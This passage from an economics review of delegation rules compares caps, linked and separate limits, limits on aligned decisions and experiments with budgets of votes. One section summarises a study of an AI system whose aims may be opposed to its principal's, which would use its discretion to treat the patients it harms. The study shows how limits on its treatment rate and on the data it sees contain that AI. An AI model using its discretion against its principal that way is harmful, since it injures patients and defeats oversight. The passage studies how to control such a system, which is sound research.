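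| 0.6 | Disk of radius 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| 0.6 | Full discretion | 0.053 | 0.053 |

At λ = 0.4, the small disk raises the worst-case loss by only 0.011 and cuts the ordinary loss by 0.046. A principal would refuse it only if she were very worried about odd trade-offs. At λ = 0.6, the two risks are about equal in size, so the choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the agent is ordinary.

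Alonso and colleagues also show that full discretion gives the best guarantee when the parties agree on enough of the decisions, even if they disagree on the rest.

### Why the two theories disagree

Frankel's principal knows how the agent will make up for a restriction but not what his ideal is, while the principal in Alonso and colleagues' model knows the opposite, so neither theory is simply more cautious. A fixed total forces the agent to cut back and relies on him to spread the cut as the principal would. To use one, she needs to know a great deal about his trade-offs but nothing about his ideal.

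The key assumption is that the agent weighs all the decisions in the same known way. In Frankel's model, one payoff function applies to every decision, apart from differences in importance that both parties recognise. Lists also depend on this assumption. Suppose the list is 1/3 and 2/3, and the gardener's ideal amounts of water are 0.9 for the first bed and 0.7 for the second. If he cares mostly about the second bed, he will give it the 2/3, even though he and the director both think the first bed is drier.

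The theories also differ in whether they allow lotteries, but this doesn't explain the conflict. *Random Cap* (2026) points out that Alonso and colleagues prove convex sets best only among rules without lotteries, whereas Frankel allows them. A fixed total involves no lottery, so it is among the rules that Alonso and colleagues compare and reject.

Between known trade-offs and completely unknown ones there is a middle ground, and the uniform example gives a sense of it. Let the director set the total at the sum of her expected ideals, and suppose the gardener cares k times as much about one decision as about the other. He takes a share 1/(k + 1) of the cut from the decision he cares about more and the rest from the other. Her expected loss is

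1/12 + 2x²·(4b² + 1/6), where x = (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)).

| k | Bias 0.25 | Bias 0.67 | Bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1.5 | 0.092 | 0.122 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.191 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.433 | 2.993 |

If she fixes both decisions herself, she loses 0.167 in every column. At a bias of 0.25, the fixed total does better than this until the gardener cares roughly 4.4 times as much about one decision as the other. At a bias of 0.67, it does better only until that ratio reaches roughly 1.8.

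The first row shows Frankel's result that the size of the bias doesn't matter. In every other row it matters a lot, because a more biased agent has to cut more and so can cut more in the wrong places. A principal who fixes the total because she doesn't know how biased the agent is should therefore first be fairly sure that the agent cares about the decisions equally.

That is plausible when the decisions are of the same kind, such as water for ten similar beds or grades for thirty students. It is much less plausible when they are of different kinds, such as water, fertiliser, labour and new plants, because the director has no particular reason to think the gardener would give up an hour of labour on the same terms as she would.

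Alonso and colleagues, however, guard against an extremely wide set of agents. It includes a gardener who reacts to a cap on water by changing his planting in a way nobody could have foreseen. A director who has worked with him for a few seasons can probably rule out such a reaction, and she could then keep a limit that their theory rejects.

### An agent that may want the opposite

In both theories, even the worst agent is of some use. Frankel's agent wants higher actions in higher states, and the agent in Alonso and colleagues' model has an ideal that the principal knows. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI system whose aims are either the same as the principal's or exactly opposite, and the principal can't tell which.

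The AI decides which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it does harm, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The principal knows the success rate in each group of patients but not how success depends on patients' other characteristics. She can fix the share of each group that the AI must treat, and she can restrict the data it sees so that the success probability it can infer for any patient stays between a lower and an upper bound.

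A principal who looked only at the worst case would never use the AI, because an opponent can use any discretion against her. Fudenberg and Liang therefore judge each design by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, and trace the frontier of designs where improving one case would make the other worse.

Suppose a treatment works for 4/9 of a group. If the AI must treat exactly 4/9 of the group and sees unrestricted data, an aligned AI treats everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while an opposed AI treats only people who would be harmed, for −4/9. Lowering the share treated shrinks the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally. A limit on the treatment rate therefore reduces how much the principal can lose, but the ratio of possible gain to possible loss stays at one to one.

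Restricting the AI's data improves the ratio of best-case gain to worst-case loss. Suppose the AI must treat 1/6 of the group. It can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but never those whose chance of success is below 1/3. An aligned AI picks people who will all benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. At worst, an opposed AI picks people of whom only a third benefit, for a payoff of −1/18. The best-case gain is therefore three times the worst-case loss. If the principal puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this design is worth 1/36 and is the best available. At the same weight but with unrestricted data, the principal does best to treat nobody.

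The best restriction is one-sided. In a group where treatment usually fails, the AI may see anything that identifies patients who will benefit, but only limited evidence about which patients it would harm. In a group where treatment usually works, the restriction is reversed. The principal relies on the AI first in groups whose success rate is close to 1/2. For example, if three groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, she withdraws the AI from the 1/10 group first as she puts more weight on the worst case, then from the 7/10 group, and last from the 4/9 group.

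The fixed treatment rate resembles Frankel's list with only two actions, "treat" and "don't treat". It fully controls an AI that only wants to treat too many people, since that AI would still choose the right people. If the AI's aims oppose the principal's, the rate limits only the number of mistakes, so she also has to limit what the AI can learn. She can't do that in the other models. Fudenberg and Liang leave the case of partly overlapping aims for future work.

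## The case for a separate limit on each decision

With separate limits, the principal does not need to know the agent's trade-offs, provided the agent's payoff is a sum of losses, one for each decision. The agent then sets each action as close to his ideal as its range allows, however heavily he weighs water against fertiliser. Under a weighted cap, the agent's weights determine where he cuts back. There is also a case for separate limits when the principal knows the agent's aims but not how the states are distributed, and when different people control different decisions.

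### One decision with unknown odds

McGovern and colleagues begin with a single decision. Like He and colleagues, they assume that the principal doesn't know how likely each state is and can use lotteries, but they also let the bias vary with the state. A rule's guarantee is the principal's highest expected loss under that rule, across all possible probabilities of the states, so a lower guarantee is better.

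Suppose the director's ideal amount of water, x, can be anything from 0 to 1, and the gardener always wants half as much again. Their formulas then give a rule with three regions:

- When x is below 4/9, the gardener gets his own ideal amount. The two of them disagree by less than 2/9, so the director can afford to give way.
- When x is between 4/9 and 2/3, each report leads to its own lottery. The average amount is 2x − (9/8)x², which lies between the two ideals, and the variance rises with x.
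- When x is above 2/3, every report leads to the same lottery, with an average of 5/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15.

The third region starts at 2/3 because the gardener then wants exactly 1, which is also what the director wants when x is 1. The gardener at 2/3 ranks all lotteries the same way the director does at 1. For the gardener to report honestly at 2/3, he must like the lottery for that report at least as much as the one for a report of 1. When x is 1, the director has the same preference, so she gains nothing by assigning a different lottery to a report of 1.

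In the middle region, the average gets closer to the director's ideal as x rises, but the extra variance cancels the gain, so her loss stays constant. Her loss is the same when x is 1, and it is no higher in any other state. Her expected loss is therefore at most 4/81, or about 0.049, whatever the odds of each state. The best plain cap, at 0.75, limits her expected loss to 0.0625, and full discretion limits it to 0.25.

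With a constant bias, the two parties disagree by the same amount in every state, and there is no longer a region where the agent gets his ideal. The rule below is for a bias of 1/4, in the usual notation where the agent's ideal is the state itself.

| State | Principal's ideal | Average action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
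| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The guarantee is 0.0594, the same as under He and colleagues' rule, compared with 0.0625 under full discretion or the plain cap. To get the extra 5%, the director would have to do something like toss a coin between 0.42 and 0.83 units of water in dry seasons.

She could gain more by learning a little about the states, such as their average, which she might know from a few years of records even if she knew nothing else about the distribution. Jia shows in *Random Cap* that the best rule is then to draw a cap at random and announce it before the agent chooses freely below it. With a bias of 1/4 and an average state of 1/2, the cap is 0.75 half the time, 0.25 about 7% of the time, and between the two the rest of the time. The guarantee improves to 0.0540.

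The lottery helps because every fixed cap does badly against some distribution with the right average. If the principal knew the distribution, the best fixed cap would do at least as well as any random one.

Knowing the average also improves what a fixed cap can guarantee, but only when the average is above 1 − 2b. If the average is 0.8, a fixed cap of 0.65 guarantees 0.040 and the best random cap guarantees 0.034. Knowing that most seasons are dry therefore helps the director much more than randomizing the cap.

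### Many decisions whose states may move together

Suppose there are several decisions, and each party's ideal action depends on the state in the same way for every decision. McGovern and colleagues prove that no joint rule can give the principal a better guarantee than applying the single-decision rule to each decision separately, even if the joint rule uses lotteries and takes all the agent's reports into account.

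In the worst case, every decision has the same state. Suppose all ten flower beds are always equally dry, and their dryness follows the distribution that is worst for a single bed. The director could turn any joint rule for the ten beds into a rule for one bed by asking the gardener for his report, working out the ten amounts the joint rule prescribes, and picking one at random.

The ideals are the same for every bed, so the gardener has the same incentive to be honest under the new rule as under the joint one. The director's expected loss on the one bed equals her average loss per bed under the joint rule. No rule for one bed can do better against this distribution than the best single-decision rule, so the joint rule can't do better on average per bed either. Separate rules achieve the same guarantee however the states are related, because the loss on each bed depends only on that bed's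 state.

This argument supports separate lotteries but has little bearing on plain ranges. If an ordinary menu contains the agent's ideal combination for even one possible state, the principal loses b² on every decision in that state, whether or not the menu links the decisions. With two decisions and a bias of 1/4, separate caps of 0.5 guarantee a total loss of 0.125. A ceiling of 1 on the sum gives the same guarantee, as does full discretion.

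The argument does support a plain box of separate caps if the principal knows how each state is distributed but not how the states are related. Suppose she knows that each state is uniform. If the states are always equal, any joint rule again reduces to a rule for one decision, and for one uniform state with a constant bias, no rule does better than the ordinary cap, even if it uses a lottery. The box loses the same amount however the states are related, so no other rule can offer her a better guarantee.

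At a bias of 1/4, the box loses 0.0833 on two decisions, however the two states are related. The best ceiling on the sum for independent states is 0.65. That ceiling loses 0.0643 if the states are independent but 0.102 if they are always equal.

Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, proved the corresponding result for problems with payments. His principal also knows the distribution of each hidden fact but not how the facts are related, and she gets the best guarantee by dealing with each one separately. Gravin and Lu, in *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*, describe a monopolist who sells several items to one buyer. The monopolist knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each item, but not whether a buyer who values one item highly tends to value the others highly.

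### Unequal biases

McGovern and colleagues don't require the decisions to be identical. Their theorem still holds if one decision is a copy of another with different units, a different starting point or relabelled states. It holds even if the agent wants too much on one decision and too little on another.

Unequal biases can satisfy this condition, but only if the principal's ideals vary in the same proportion. Biases of 0.4 on water and 0.2 on fertiliser satisfy it if her ideal amount of water ranges twice as widely as her ideal amount of fertiliser. If both ideals range from 0 to 1, constant biases must be equal in size.

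Outside this condition, McGovern and colleagues say only that linking might help. It does help when the biases are large. Suppose the director's ideal on each decision can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the biases are 1 and 2. Because these biases are so large, the best separate rule ignores the gardener and fixes each action at 0.5. If both of the director's ideals are 1, she loses 0.25 on each decision, for a total of 0.5.

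Suppose she instead requires only that the first action plus twice the second equal 1.5. Because the weights match the biases, the gardener chooses, of the pairs that satisfy this, the one closest to her ideal. Her loss is again highest when both ideals are 0 or both are 1, but that maximum is now (3 − 1.5)²/5, or 0.45, which is lower than under the separate limits.

Koessler and Martimort showed that a principal can gain from linking decisions even when they all depend on the same state, provided the biases differ. The case for separate rules is therefore stronger for ten similar flower beds than for the gardener's four adjustments, where the director has no reason to expect the bias on each adjustment to be in the same proportion to the range of her own ideal choices.

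### How much the worst case should count

Even with equal biases, the theorem shows only that linked rules can't have a better guarantee than separate ones. Sometimes a linked rule has the same guarantee and does better outside the worst case.

Suppose a director delegates two decisions to a gardener who has a bias of 1 on each, and the director's ideals p₁ and p₂ lie between 0 and 1. The best separate rule fixes each action at 0.5, and she loses (p₁ − 0.5)² + (p₂ − 0.5)². If she fixes only the sum, at 1, she loses (p₁ + p₂ − 1)²/2, which is never larger. The two losses are the same when p₁ and p₂ are equal, and fixing the sum halves her expected loss when the ideals are independent and uniform. If she is sure that the gardener cares equally about both decisions, she has no reason to prefer the separate rule, however cautious she is about the states.

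With smaller biases, she has to weigh one risk against another. In the uniform example with a bias of 1/4, suppose she thinks the two states are either independent or always equal. The box then has a lower expected loss than the ceiling of 0.65 does only if she thinks the states are at least about as likely to be always equal as independent.

For most pairs of decisions, that would be a strange belief. The director would hardly expect the garden to need the most new plants on the days when it needs the most fertiliser, though a drought may raise the need for both water and labour. If her records show that the needs are only loosely related, she gives something up to protect against a case she doesn't expect. The worst case is more relevant to a new garden in an unfamiliar climate, where one unforeseen problem could affect every decision at once.

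The choice of worst case can also reverse the conclusion. Frankel's principal knows how the states are distributed but not what the agent wants, and the rules with the best guarantee link the decisions. The same is true when payments are possible. Carroll's seller, who doesn't know how the buyer's values for the goods are related, should price each good separately. In Deb and Roesler's *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, the seller doesn't know what the buyer will learn about the goods before buying, and the best guarantee comes from pure bundling, which means offering all the goods as a single package. To justify separate limits on grounds of safety, a principal therefore has to say what she is unsure about.

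### When different people set the limits

A principal can link decisions only if she controls all of them. Koessler and Martimort also study two principals who each control one action of the same agent. Suppose the parks director sets the rules for mowing while a conservation officer sets the rules for weeding. As before, the gardener knows how fast everything is growing, s, and wants to put s into each job. The director wants 0.2 more mowing than the gardener does, and the officer wants 0.4 more weeding.

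If the gardener reports to each of them privately, each sets the limit they would set if the other didn't exist, which is a floor of 0.4 on mowing and 0.8 on weeding. Neither can set terms that depend on the gap between the jobs, so they miss the saving of about 5% that the best joint curve would bring.

The director can set a lower floor if the gardener also dislikes doing the jobs in unequal amounts. The officer still sets a floor of 0.8 on weeding, and in slow seasons this high floor leads the gardener to do more mowing as well. If the squared difference between the jobs counts a fifth as much to him as a squared miss on either one, the director's floor falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and she is better off.

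A stronger taste for equal amounts can hurt the director. For example, if she agreed with the gardener about mowing, she would want him to choose freely, but the officer's floor would push mowing above what either wanted. The director's rule can't hurt the officer in the same way, since the officer's payoff doesn't depend on it.

Separate limits are much less stable when the gardener makes a single public report to both the director and the officer. Suppose the director agrees with the gardener about mowing and sets it equal to the growth rate he reports. If the officer keeps the floor of 0.8 on weeding, the officer's expected loss is 0.075. If the officer instead demands 0.4 more weeding than the reported growth rate, the gardener will understate growth by 0.2, except in the slowest seasons. He then gets 0.2 less mowing and 0.2 more weeding than he wants. The officer's expected loss falls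 to 0.035, while the director's rises from zero to 0.035.

In effect, the officer has penalized the gardener for a low report with too little mowing, which harms the director. Koessler and Martimort prove that at least one principal can always gain from a change of this kind, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of fixed rules that each principal would keep given the other's. The proof covers continuous rules with at most a few kinks, and leaves open whether the principals might settle on random rules. A city that divides control between two offices can expect each to keep its own simple limit only if neither can make its rule depend on what the gardener tells the other.

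### Two agents who each know part of the facts

Linking is again possible if one principal controls both decisions and delegates each to a different agent. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies a principal who wants each of two actions to suit its own state but also wants the actions to fit together. Each agent knows only his own state and cares only about his own action.

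They consider rules that involve no chance and make honest reporting best for each agent, whatever the other agent reports. Every such rule amounts to giving each agent a set of allowed actions that depends only on the other agent's report. Under fairly general conditions, the best sets are intervals whose endpoints never fall as the other agent's report rises.

Their application is a company with a headquarters and two divisions. Each division manager wants an action that suits local conditions, while headquarters minimises

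λ₀(a₁ − a₂)² + λ₁(a₁ − s₁)² + λ₂(a₂ − s₂)².

Headquarters puts weight λ₀ on coordination and weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the two divisions' fit with their own conditions. Contingent intervals are optimal here if the states are independent and have smooth, log-concave densities.

Suppose all three weights are equal and both states are uniform between 0 and 1. If the second division reports r and always gets its ideal action, the best range for the first division is from 2r/3 to (2r + 1)/3. When r is 0, for example, the first division may choose an action no higher than 1/3.

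But headquarters restricts the second division as well. If the first reports a high state, headquarters won't let the second go below 0.4, so the first doesn't have to come down as far to meet it, and its upper limit at r = 0 rises to 0.6. Gan and colleagues show that the ranges are best when each limit moves with the other division's report until it meets the other division's corresponding limit, then stays constant. In this example, the first division may choose between 0 and 0.6 when the second reports 0, between 0.33 and 0.67 when it reports 0.5, and between 0.4 and 1 when it reports 1.

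| Rule | Expected loss to headquarters |
|---|---|
| Full discretion for both divisions | 0.167 |
| Best fixed range for each (0.33 to 0.67) | 0.093 |
| Best ranges that depend on the other's report | 0.071 |
| Headquarters observes both states | 0.056 |

Fixed ranges do much better than full discretion, and letting each range depend on the other division's report removes about 60% of the remaining avoidable loss. If headquarters cares more about coordination, both divisions get less freedom. If it cares more about one division's local fit, that division gets more freedom and the other gets less.

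A single agent in charge of both actions would distort one report to loosen the limit on the other action. With a separate manager for each division, neither manager can affect his own range by lying, and neither cares about the other's range. The managers might still collude, since both can sometimes gain by agreeing on false reports and then choosing from the resulting ranges. Headquarters can prevent this by choosing both actions itself based on the reports, since Gan and colleagues show that no joint lie can then help one manager without hurting the other.

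## Decisions on which principal and agent agree

The gardener wants too much water, but he and the director may agree completely about when to replant the flower beds. Replanting is then an aligned decision, meaning that both parties have the same ideal action in every state. Most plans contain several aligned decisions. Economists have reached four different conclusions about how to treat them, although leaving them to the agent seems the obvious policy. Depending on the model, the principal should leave these decisions free, cap them, attach risk to them, or give up all her limits, including those on decisions where the two parties disagree.

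### Leaving them free

Frankel's weighted cap gives an aligned decision a weight of zero, so the gardener can replant whenever he likes without using any of his allowance. If the director restricted the date, she would only move it away from the one they both want.

This reasoning assumes that she can learn nothing from the replanting date about how much water he needs. Suppose dry seasons call for both more water and later replanting. A late date is then evidence that he needs more water. If she allows slightly more water with later dates, he will replant slightly too late in order to get it. As with the gap between mowing and weeding, she loses less from a small enough distortion than she gains from linking water to the date, so some link is worth having.

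Like the proof for normally distributed states, this reasoning also assumes that a wrong date hurts both parties equally. If it hurts the principal much less than the agent, she can use it as a penalty.

### Attaching risk to them

Suppose the gardener weighs a squared error in the date as heavily as one in water, while the director weighs it only κ times as heavily as one in water, where κ is between 0 and 1. If the director picks the date at random, with variance V around the date the gardener prefers, he loses V and she loses only κV. Kleiner proves that when the principal cares little enough about the aligned decisions, every optimal rule puts risk on them.

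A fixed penalty wouldn't work as well. If she announced that anyone who takes extra water must replant two weeks later than he asks, he would ask for a date two weeks earlier. He can't undo a random draw this way.

For example, suppose κ is 0.1, the bias on water is 1/4, and the water state and the best date are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best plain cap allows up to 0.5 of water and gives the director an average loss of 0.0417. She then adds the option of 0.65 of water with a random date whose standard deviation is 0.28.

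| Water state | Option | Gardener's loss | Director's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 of water, his choice of date | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 of water, random date | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 of water, his choice of date | 0.160 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 of water, random date | 0.141 | 0.008 |

In both states he picks the option she would want. He takes the extra water only when the state is above 0.84, and her expected loss falls by 8%, to 0.0384. If she cared about the date as much as he does, the same option would raise her loss to 0.0499. When the state is uniformly distributed, adding such an option to the best cap can help only if κ is below 1/2.

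With a larger lottery over the date, the director could get exactly her ideal amount of water in every season. The variance of the date would rise by 2b for each unit of dryness the gardener reported, which would cancel his gain from a small exaggeration. Her expected loss would be κb, or 0.025 in the example, which is 40% less than under the cap. But few people would run a garden this way, because in the driest season the date would have a standard deviation of 0.71, while the best date varies only between 0 and 1.

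She also has to be able to commit to the randomly drawn date. Once he has chosen the extra water, both of them would be better off ignoring that date and replanting at the right time. If he expects her to give in, the penalty disappears, and he takes 0.65 whenever he wants more than about 0.57. Her expected loss is then 0.046, more than under the plain cap.

A director who can't commit to a lottery could instead offer extra water in exchange for a fixed replanting date in the middle of the range. But he gives up nothing for the water in seasons when he wants that date anyway. Adding one such option can save her only about 1%.

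### Capping them when resources are shared

A different reason to restrict the agent arises when several activities draw on one fixed pool. Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, studies a person, Ann, who divides her income between two goods and savings. She makes rules for herself in advance because she knows she will be tempted to save too little. If c is the bundle of goods and s is savings, her payoff when she makes the rules is

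θu(c; r) + v(s),

and her payoff when she spends the money is

θu(c; r) + βv(s), with β between 0 and 1.

The planner is the principal and the spender is the agent. The hidden facts are θ, which determines how much the spender needs to spend overall, and r, which determines how useful each good is. A smaller β means a stronger temptation to overspend. Both would divide any given amount of spending between the two goods in the same way.

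An earlier version, *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015), has the same structure, but the principal is a society that sets spending rules for its government. The two disagree about how much to leave for private consumption but agree on how to divide public spending among services.

This is a weaker kind of agreement than the one about the replanting date. The spender wants more of both goods than the planner does, because the money comes out of savings. The difference between their payoffs depends only on savings, so Frankel's approach would suggest a savings floor and no limits on the goods. But Galperti finds that when the bias is weak, the best combination of a savings floor and caps on the goods always includes a binding cap on at least one good.

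A similar problem arises in the garden if the gardener has 100 hours to divide among the roses, the lawn and the irrigation pipes. He neglects the pipes because nobody admires them. Suppose the value of each job is a weight times the logarithm of the hours spent on it, so each party would divide the hours in proportion to their own weights. When the roses and the lawn both need a lot of attention, the director's weights are 4 on each and 2 on the pipes. When only one needs a lot, the weight on the other falls to 2. The gardener's weights are the same except that he puts 1.6 on the pipes.

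| Season | Allocation | Roses | Lawn | Pipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both need attention | Director's ideal | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Both need attention | Gardener's choice without limits | 41.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Roses need attention | Director's ideal | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Roses need attention | Gardener's choice without limits | 52.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 |
| Roses need attention | Gardener's choice with roses capped at 50 | 50 | 27.8 | 22.2 |

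A floor of 20 hours on the pipes gives the director her ideal allocation when both jobs need attention. It has no effect when only the roses do, because the gardener already spends 21.1 hours on the pipes. She could raise the floor to 25, but this would hurt her about twice as much in a season when both jobs need attention as it would help her in a season when only the roses do.

Instead, she can keep the floor at 20 and cap the roses and the lawn at 50 hours each. When the roses need attention, he has 2.6 hours left for other jobs. He puts more than half of them into the lawn, where she doesn't want them, and the rest into the pipes. Her loss in that season still falls by 31%. These limits are the best combination of floors and caps if both jobs need attention in 60% of seasons, the roses alone in 20%, and the lawn alone in 20%.

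The cap works because moving a little time between roses and lawn loses almost no value, while an extra hour on the pipes is worth 25% more to the director than the hour of gardening it replaces. The loss is small because, without limits, he makes the last hour on the roses and the last hour on the lawn equally valuable.

The caps no longer help when the agent's bias is strong. Suppose the gardener values the pipes only a fifth as much as the director does. He spends only as much time on them as the floor requires, so every hour he can't spend on the roses goes to the lawn. The director does best with a floor of about 22 hours on the pipes and no caps. Galperti concludes that an agent with a weaker bias may face more rules than one with a stronger bias, so a long list of rules isn't evidence that the principal distrusts the agent.

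The caps also depend on uncertainty about how to divide the hours. If the director knew in advance how much attention the roses and the lawn would need relative to each other, a floor on the pipes would be enough under mild conditions on the distribution of θ. Enough of the freed hours must also go to the pipes. If the gardener treated the lawn as a near-perfect substitute for the roses, he might move almost all of those hours to the lawn. Galperti rules this out by assuming that the value of each good doesn't depend on the amount of the other, and also gives a more general condition.

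The published version adds that the caps can sometimes replace the floor. In one example, Ann likes to shop for clothes with one friend and try restaurants with another, and spends more on both when all three go out together. If her needs on those joint outings are high enough, the two caps already limit her total spending, and a savings floor would only make her save too much.

The 2015 version also covers an agent who spends too much on the item in dispute, such as a worker who spends too long chatting. A manager may be able to measure time spent on a particular task but not time spent chatting. Requiring a minimum number of hours on even one task then works better than full discretion, although it takes some time away from the other tasks.

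Both versions compare only separate floors and caps, leaving out joint limits. In the garden example, the director could offer just three allocations of hours to roses, lawn and pipes: (40, 40, 20), (50, 25, 25) and (25, 50, 25). The gardener would choose the director's ideal in every season, even if he valued the pipes only a fifth as much as she does. He can limit the pipes to 20 hours only by giving the roses and the lawn equal hours, which he dislikes when one needs more attention than the other. The menu works perfectly because there are only three kinds of season, and it would be too rigid for a continuous range of needs. Still, the example shows that a cap on an activity without conflict may be an inferior substitute for a joint rule.

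### Giving up every limit

Alonso and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a principal who knows the agent's ideal actions but not how he makes trade-offs. They consider n₁ decisions with conflict and n₂ aligned ones, where each state lies between 0 and 1 and every combination of states has a density of at least γ. The principal's loss on each decision is the size of the miss raised to the power q. Full discretion is then the only rule with the best guarantee if

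n₂/n₁ > (1 + q)·2^q/γ.

With quadratic loss (q = 2) and independent uniform states (γ = 1), the threshold is 12 aligned decisions for each decision with conflict. If the loss is proportional to the error instead of its square, the threshold is 4. If some combinations of states are only half as likely as under the uniform distribution, the threshold doubles.

The figure of 12 matches a simple comparison of losses. The principal loses 1/12 on average when a uniform decision is fixed at its midpoint, and so loses 1 on average when twelve are fixed. That is also the most the principal can lose on a single conflicted decision if both parties' ideals lie between 0 and 1. The bound therefore covers even the most severe conflict, and far fewer aligned decisions may be enough when the conflict is milder.

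For example, suppose the bias on water is 1/4, the replanting date is the only aligned decision, and the director caps water at 0.5. In a season when the gardener wants 0.9, the director can't tell which date he will combine with 0.5 of water. He would choose the date they both want if he could have his ideal amount of water, but the cap prevents that. In the worst case, he picks the date furthest from the one they both want, and her loss from the date alone averages 0.58 over the possible best dates. Under full discretion, she loses only 0.0625. The same comparison rules out any other cap that restricts only water.

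Alonso and colleagues call such decisions "superficially aligned" because the agreement covers only what the agent would do without restrictions. If the decisions interact, restricting one can change what the agent chooses on another. A gardener with less water may change the planting date, and not necessarily in the way the director would. But if the director knows that the gardener's payoff is a sum of separate losses, one for each decision, a cap on water doesn't affect the date he chooses. She can then keep the cap and leave the date free, and the same holds for any number of aligned decisions.

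The result also depends on how much she cares about the aligned decisions. By the same comparison, if she gave them a tenth of the weight of the others, the threshold would rise from 12 to 120. Giving up her limits makes sense when mistakes on the aligned decisions would harm her a lot. If they would do her little harm, it makes sense to put risk on those decisions instead.

### What to check before leaving a decision free

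Few principals can commit to a lottery that both parties would want to cancel, and few know so little about an agent that they must expect the worst possible response to a cap. For most plans, it is more useful to check whether the aligned decision uses a shared resource.

Suppose the director and the gardener agree about how many new tools the garden needs, but the money for tools and fertiliser comes from the same account. If the gardener overvalues fertiliser, he will buy too few tools, so their agreement about tools doesn't justify leaving those purchases to him. The director could set a minimum for tools or a maximum for fertiliser. She can safely leave the tools to him if tools and fertiliser have separate accounts and his choice of tools doesn't depend on how much fertiliser he can use.

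## How people and firms behave under linked limits

The case for linking decisions depends on an agent with a limited allowance using it roughly where the principal would have, and understanding the rule well enough to see that doing so is in his own interest. Economists have tested this mainly in laboratory voting games. Outside the laboratory, colleges have capped average grades and regulators have capped average prices.

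### A budget of strong claims

Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints*, tested a quota of the kind Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed. Pairs of subjects chose between two versions of a project and always disagreed. The subject whose version won earned 60 pence if their preference was strong and 30 pence if it was weak, and the other earned nothing. Strong and weak preferences were equally likely, and each subject knew only their own. Each reported "strong" or "weak", the stronger report won, and a coin toss settled ties.

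With no further rule, subjects always do better by reporting "strong". In a group of 24 who played 40 rounds with changing partners, half reported "strong" every time. Another 24 played the same game but could report "strong" at most 20 times. Engelmann and Grimm also tried several versions without this limit that gave subjects more chance to build trust.

| Version of the game | Weak preferences reported truthfully | Strong preferences reported truthfully | Efficiency |
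|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners, no budget | 7.0% | 97.2% | 52.4% |
| Changing partners, budget of 20 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| Same partner throughout | 11.6% | 97.9% | 55.0% |
| Same partner, true preferences revealed after each round | 5.6% | 98.8% | 52.4% |
| Same partner, four projects per round | 19.1% | 92.4% | 56.6% |
| Free choice of partners | 30.9% | 93.8% | 62.1% |

Efficiency is 50% if everyone always reports "strong" and 100% if everyone tells the truth. The budget therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the possible gain, or nearly 80% after correcting for reports distorted by a spent or unused budget. Engelmann and Grimm (2012) describe this as "nearly all achievable efficiency gains" in the published version, *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, which slightly overstates the result. Subjects who told the truth whenever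 the budget allowed would have lost only about 3 percentage points of efficiency.

Caution explains some of the rest. Several subjects wrote afterwards that having a run of strong preferences early on made them worry about using up their budget, so they held some back. Only 4 of the 24 told the truth every time they could. An agent who must decide on each flower bed before seeing the next could make the same mistake, even if he agreed with the principal about everything.

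The other rows suggest that a principal can't rely on people to budget their own claims. Subjects who faced the same partner for 40 rounds exaggerated almost as much as strangers did, and seeing afterwards who had lied didn't reduce the exaggeration. Engelmann and Grimm think the pairs couldn't agree on how many strong claims were too many, a limit that an announced budget sets for them.

The experiment is small. Each of the two main versions had only three groups that never mixed, so the statistical test couldn't give a p-value below 0.1 however large the difference was. The experimenters also knew the true odds and set the budget to match, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the principal gets it wrong.

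### Votes to spread over several issues

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, gave subjects more freedom. Two people with opposite wishes on several issues each had six votes to divide among the issues. Whoever put more votes on an issue won it, and a coin toss settled ties. The amounts a subject could win across the issues always added up to 600 euro cents. Of the 162 subjects, a third faced two issues at a time, a third faced three and a third faced six. They played 50 rounds against randomly chosen opponents.

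In the scores below, 0 is the result of tossing a coin on every issue and 100 is the highest total payoff the pair could reach.

| | Two issues | Three issues | Six issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual subjects | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| Theoretical equilibrium | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Simulation: random votes, but never fewer on an issue worth more | 71 | 74 | 75 |
| Simulation: honest ranking of the issues | 74 | 84 | 93 |

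Subjects learned to exaggerate. For someone who values two issues at 400 and 200 cents, the best strategy is to put all six votes on the first issue, although splitting them four and two would reflect those values. The share of subjects playing the best strategy with two issues rose from 47% to 83% over the first 15 rounds. With three issues, the equilibrium is much harder to work out, and no more than 48% of subjects played it in any round.

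The subjects still did well, because they nearly always got the order right. They put fewer votes on a more valuable issue in only 4% of cases, and eight people made half of those errors. In the simulations, even random votes score above 70 as long as they follow the right order. This is encouraging for a principal who uses a list, since the agent then only has to give a ranking. With six issues, the simulated ranking rule beat the subjects, although the simulation assumes that everyone ranks honestly and without mistakes.

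An earlier experiment by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) let voters save votes for later decisions without knowing how much they would care about them. According to Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, payoffs were also close to the prediction, even though subjects didn't follow the equilibrium exactly.

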